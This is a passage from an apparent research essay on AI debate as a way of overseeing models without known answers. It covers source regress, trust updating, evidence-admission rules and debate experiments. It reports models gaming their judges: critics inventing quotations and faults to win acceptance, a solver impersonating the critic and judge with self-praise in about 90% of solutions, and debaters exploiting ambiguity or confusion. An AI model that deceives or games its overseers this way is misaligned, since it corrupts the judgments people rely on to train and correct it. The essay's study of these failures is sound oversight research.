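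In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on earlier questions, which seems like the most natural substitute for a known answer, gave no guide to whose estimates of long-range risk to believe. When 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, accuracy on them had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-range risk. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will be a fairer test, because those questions look eight years ahead instead of two or three.

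Comparing a judge's forecast with a market price avoids the noise of single outcomes. If a question trades at 70%, an experimenter can see that a judge at 60% is ten points off the market price without needing 340 questions. This works well for testing whether debate brings a poorly informed judge up to the level of the market. It can't show that debate beats the market, because any improvement on the price would count as an error. Markets with enough money in them to be informative also exist mainly for events that will be settled soon, when experimenters could wait for the answer instead.

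## What verification can rest on in an open world

When there is no known answer to score a judge against, the verdict can only be as good as the evidence. On the web, a judge who doubts one source usually has to consult another. If every source needs another to support it, the result is a regress, and a judge with limited time has to stop somewhere.

### One claim, followed down

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a town's tap water contained too much lead last spring, when the legal limit was 10 micrograms per litre. The debater arguing that it did quotes the local newspaper as saying "tests found 14 micrograms". A program confirms that the words are on the page, which answers the easiest of the five questions about a quotation. The judge still needs to know whether the newspaper is right.

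The judge could look at the newspaper's record, and the debater cites a website that rates it highly for accuracy. The site's raters compared a sample of the newspaper's articles with other reports, so the score is only as reliable as those reports. The judge can look up the raters too, but will find only what other people have written about them.

The judge could also trace the figure to its source. The newspaper got it from a residents' group, which got it from a laboratory. The laboratory has a certificate from an accreditation body, whose inspectors send it samples containing a known amount of lead and check its results. The inspectors know the amount because a chemist weighed it on a balance that somebody had tested with a standard weight, which hardly anyone will dispute. But the only evidence that the bottle of water the laboratory tested came from a tap in the town is a form that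 a volunteer signed. Nobody can sample last spring's water again, so the judge has to decide whether to take the volunteer's word.

If six links in this trail could fail, and each holds 95% of the time independently of the others, all six hold 74% of the time. If a broken trail is equally likely to produce a "yes" or a "no", a judge who began at 50% should end at 87%.

The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, which is the position a debate judge is always in. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held that someone's bare statement is a reason to believe what they say unless there are stronger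 reasons not to. Goldman points out that this default doesn't help when two experts disagree, because the novice can't believe both.

### Does the verdict then rest on prior beliefs?

A sceptic can turn the regress into an argument against verification.

1. A source's record of reliability rests on further sources.
2. The judge has limited time, so at some point must accept something without proof.
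3. Whatever the judge accepts without proof is a prior belief.
4. The verdict therefore reflects the judge's prior beliefs, not the evidence.

Some track records rest on outcomes rather than on further sources. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, give the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability anyone can work out by comparing its results with what happened later. They acknowledge that this treats the final outcome as certain, and that a philosopher could ask why. But the birth of a baby is much harder to dispute than the result of a test. Most web pages are hard to judge this way, since hardly any come with a list of past claims that somebody has compared with outcomes.

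The judge must stop checking somewhere. Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, accepts this in his reply to *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), a question posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. When no rounds remain, Christiano's judge makes a best guess and has little confidence in anything that is hard to establish directly. If rounds remain and nobody challenges a statement, the judge may assume that the debater could have defended it in those rounds. Christiano thinks the open research question is how much a judge can infer from that.

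The claim that the judge falls back on prior beliefs doesn't distinguish beliefs about the disputed question from beliefs about whether a source can answer it. People who disagree about whether a town's water is safe can agree that chemists can measure lead. A judge can often check a source's opportunity and ability to know something without having an opinion on the matter itself. In Goldman's example, a juror who has no idea who committed a crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and how well they did on eyesight tests.

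The danger comes when judges use their opinion of the claim to assess the source. Von Sydow and colleagues study the philosopher Erik Olsson's model of this, in which each report changes both the judge's belief in the claim and their trust in the source. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that the water is safe and thinks a source is right about two thirds of the time, without being certain of that figure. The source keeps reporting that the water is unsafe.

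| Reports heard | Judge's belief that the water is safe | Judge's trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 67% |
| One | 82% | 55% |
| Two | 79% | 47% |
| Three | 81% | below 47% |

After two reports, the judge thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so the third report makes the water seem safer. A judge who began with a 10% belief that the water was safe would trust the same source more after one report (74%). In the simulations, agents who worked alone and updated their trust in this way did no better than agents whose trust never changed, unless they had some prior knowledge. When 50 agents could communicate, some groups split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs, although the agents had no motive to prefer either answer.

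A verdict can depend on both the judge's priors and the evidence, to varying degrees. Suppose two judges give a claim 20% and 80%, and both accept that a stopping point is right 60% of the time. If it supports the claim, they move to 27% and 86%, so their priors still decide which side each favours. If they accept that it is right 99% of the time, they move to 96% and 99.7%. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, human judges moved towards the truth when about half of them had started with the wrong belief, which could not happen if verdicts only repeated priors.

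Panels of judges are a less dependable remedy. When Carro and colleagues had copies of one model discuss a verdict, judges in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

### Safer places to stop

The sceptic's argument therefore depends on how good the stopping points are, and they vary a great deal.

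| Where the judge stops | What it can settle | What the judge accepts without proof |
|---|---|---|
| A record that creates a fact, such as a statute or a court's judgment | What the law says or the court decided | The copy is genuine and still in force |
| A record that reports a fact, such as accident statistics | What the office wrote down | The office found out and reported honestly |
| Raw data | Whether the published figures follow from the data | The data are real and complete |
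| A measurement that others can repeat | What anybody would find | The thing measured has not changed since |
| A source's reputation | What other people think of it | Those people checked |

A statute is the source most like the hidden stories, because its words determine the law much as a story's words determine its plot. A debater could therefore answer the claim about New Zealand's Abortion Act by quoting the Act. A city's web page about a footbridge is also official, but the bridge may be closed even if the page lists it as open. Raw data let a judge redo the analyst's arithmetic, but not find results the analyst left out.

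For claims about the physical world, a repeatable measurement is usually the best place for a debate to stop, because a debater who thinks the result is wrong can ask someone to measure again. This is less of a safeguard if repeating the measurement takes months and the debate takes minutes. Some measurements can't be repeated at all, such as a test of last spring's water.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) offer a test that applies to all of these. A check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim would pass it, whatever the AI system replies. For example, suppose a conference schedule has to meet *J* requirements about speakers and rooms. An organiser who picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records has at least a 1/*J* chance of catching a faulty schedule.

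If a single fault affects one of 20 requirements, the organiser would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so they should check all 20 instead. If the fault affects five requirements, 11 random checks are enough. But every extra check adds a chance of rejecting a good schedule by mistake. If the organiser does each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the schedule after any slip, they will accept a good schedule only 80% of the time after 11 checks. If an opponent knows where the fault is and points it out, the organiser needs only one check.

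A quotation does badly on this test when the debater can search freely. In the earlier ten-page example, the debater could find support for a false claim 89% of the time.

### Checking a criticism and trusting it

An opponent who can point to the fault helps only if the judge then checks it. The best evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues, whose critics could agree with the solution. The researchers also reviewed transcripts of their programming and logic debates to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked for themselves instead of summarising what the models said.

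| Judge and stronger model | Debate's gain over consultancy (macro-F1) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, judging Opus 4.6 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, judging Gemini 3.1 Pro | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judging Qwen3.5-122B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B, judging gpt-oss-120B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, judging Qwen3.5-35B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

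The third gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening message, and later rebuttals added nothing.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, so the experiment can't show which problem mattered more.

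*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a debate of each kind. In one, the task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The solution rejected only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and accepted the solution. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points can't have a total of 3, because the minimum is 5. The judge worked this out for itself and changed its verdict.

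In the other debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. In its table of checks, the judge listed a special case for 0 that did not exist in the program, then dismissed the objection with high confidence. The judge had the decisive evidence, the program itself, but treated the dispute as one debater's word against the other's.

Both objections were about something the judge could work through alone. Suppose the "no" debater in the dispute about lead says that the laboratory lost its accreditation in March. A judge who can open the accreditation body's register can check this claim. Otherwise, even a conscientious judge can only decide which debater to trust. Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks that a program can mark, and they describe the extension to open-ended work as a hypothesis.

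### What a proven lie shows

In a forum post, abramdemski argues that an honest judge shouldn't automatically rule against a debater who is caught lying, because one side's lie is not evidence that the other side's answer is right. If both debaters argue badly, catching one of them in a lie shows very little about which answer is right.

How strongly a proven invention counts against a debater's answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often debaters invent things when they have the false answer than when they have the true one. Suppose they do so in 90% of debates when they have the false answer and in 10% when they have the true one. If the judge was undecided before, a proven invention makes it 90% likely that the debater responsible has the false answer. If debaters with the true answer invent things in 80% of debates, that probability is only 53%.

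*Writeup*, a 2019 account of OpenAI's debate research by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the opposite rule, under which the judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Anyone the judge catches lying or misleading therefore loses, and any statement both debaters accept counts as true. The researchers know the assumption can be false, but they argue that the rule only has to make honesty the winning strategy, so it doesn't matter what the judge does when both debaters lie. They had not worked out what would happen during training, when both may lie often.

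Training can also undo an instruction to be honest. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues prompted some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to look for faults. Both learned the same nitpicking style because they were rewarded when the judge accepted their objections. With a weaker judge, critics routinely invented quotations. Such critics gain from inventing faults whether the solution is right or wrong, so catching one doing this is little evidence of whether the solution is right.

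Punishing only proven falsehoods can also discourage debaters from explaining their claims. In abramdemski's example of a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, one debater states a total and refuses to explain it, because an explanation would only give the opponent something to attack. In a debate about web sources, a rule like this could reward the debater who cites nothing.

Honest statements are not enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers debates in which every report is accurate and the verdict is correct, but the debater still influences the judge's other beliefs by choosing how to frame the evidence.

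### Rules for admitting sources

The simplest rule lets the judge open whatever the debaters cite. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes a design in which debaters should support factual claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. Running the code tests the claim, but a paper is another source, and a judge without training in the subject may not be able to tell a good paper from a bad one. In the dispute about lead, opening the laboratory's report would at least reveal the volunteer's form.

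Opening sources takes time, which adds up when a judge has to label thousands of answers in training. It also exposes the judge to pages that may be written to persuade, so the judge should also be free to look up the publisher.

A more ambitious rule requires debaters to attack or defend a source's record. The OpenAI rules provide a structure for this. In each round both debaters give short arguments and raise objections, one disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the last round decides the debate. The debaters could move from the lead in the water to the laboratory, then to its accreditation, until they reach a question the judge can settle by checking a public register.

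This assumes that answering the narrow question also answers the wide one. If the laboratory is discredited, the judge must still decide from the other evidence whether the water was safe.

Debaters can also exploit ambiguous words. In one of Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air trapped in it, whichever was convenient. A debater could likewise defend "the newspaper is reliable" in the sense that the newspaper is generally accurate, which is easy to defend, when the argument needs it to be right about the water tests.

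Barnes and colleagues' remedy for ambiguous claims is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which meaning will later be convenient. They deliberately avoided questions that debaters could answer only from observation, after trying one about the odd behaviour of slinky springs. Videos showed what the springs did, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. Most disputes about web sources also can't be settled without observation.

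Requiring independent origins would stop debaters from passing off copies as agreement. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* formally defines sources as independent if no source's report is affected by what the others report. Somebody has to establish this for each pair of pages, and the rule can exclude the best evidence. A laboratory that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1, while two independent blogs that are each right 70% of the time together give 5.4 to 1. A rule demanding two origins would still admit the blogs and reject the laboratory.

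A copied report can still add evidence. Goldman objected to judging by the number of experts on each side, partly on the principle that sources which aren't independent add nothing. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that this principle is generally true. For example, if a blogger repeats 90% of true stories and only 50% of false ones, the repetition is evidence for a story with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, whereas it would add nothing if the blogger repeated every story.

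A judge that can return the verdict "undecided" doesn't have to invent an answer when the evidence runs out. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as an undecided one, the judge should decide only when it is at least 90% sure, so the 87% in the lead example would fall just short.

It is hard to set the debaters' rewards when the judge can answer "undecided". Suppose the debater with the false answer wins 25% of the time by arguing properly. If it tries to confuse the judge instead, the verdict is "undecided" 70% of the time and it loses the other 30%. If "undecided" is worth half a win, confusing the judge gives an average of 0.35 wins, compared with 0.25 for arguing properly. "Undecided" would have to be worth less than about 0.36 of a win to make arguing properly the better strategy, but a low reward would also tempt a debater with thin but honest evidence to exaggerate it.

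Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary training runs, and those runs did no better than training without a critic. Their problems all had an answer, so a draw was never the right verdict. The result is weak evidence about questions where a draw is sometimes right.

### Refusing outside references

The strictest rule ends the regress by admitting no outside sources. Kenton and colleagues used a version of it in 2026. Their judge could accept standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but had to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem, a competition solution, a paper or a blog post without proving the result in full. The researchers also warned the judge that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

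This works in mathematics because a solver can write out the proof on the spot. Even there, a correct answer that relies on a real theorem counts as wrong. The judge also decides which facts are well known, so the judge's prior beliefs still affect the verdict, though mostly on points no mathematician disputes. The same approach would fail for the lead in the town's water, because nobody can work out the amount from first principles and the judge would have to reject both "yes" and "no".

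The rule also failed to keep out unsupported claims. One problem was to count the possible after-lunch typing orders for a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. A solver trained without a critic assumed that the ninth letter always comes first after lunch and got 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may type that letter before lunch or at any point afterwards. The solver cited nothing, but it added remarks praising its own reasoning and attributed them to the critic and the judge. The judge repeated the solver's steps and accepted them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonations.

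Training with a critic prevented that collapse and kept the solver's accuracy near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two-point rise in peak accuracy, because without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic gave a weak judge only limited help. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and capping its replies at fifty words. Critics then bluffed, and adding a rebuttal from the solver recovered much of the lost accuracy. An exact-match check would have exposed any invented quotation from the problem or the solution, since both were in the transcript.

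The most critical open question, they say, is whether the benefits carry over to subjects without checkable answers. Judges there may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering. The tasks they have in mind include open-ended research, where a solver will have to cite sources. An intermediate experiment could still use mathematics but let solvers cite theorems from a library that contains some false ones. The experimenters would still know every right answer, but the judge would have to work out which cited theorems to believe.
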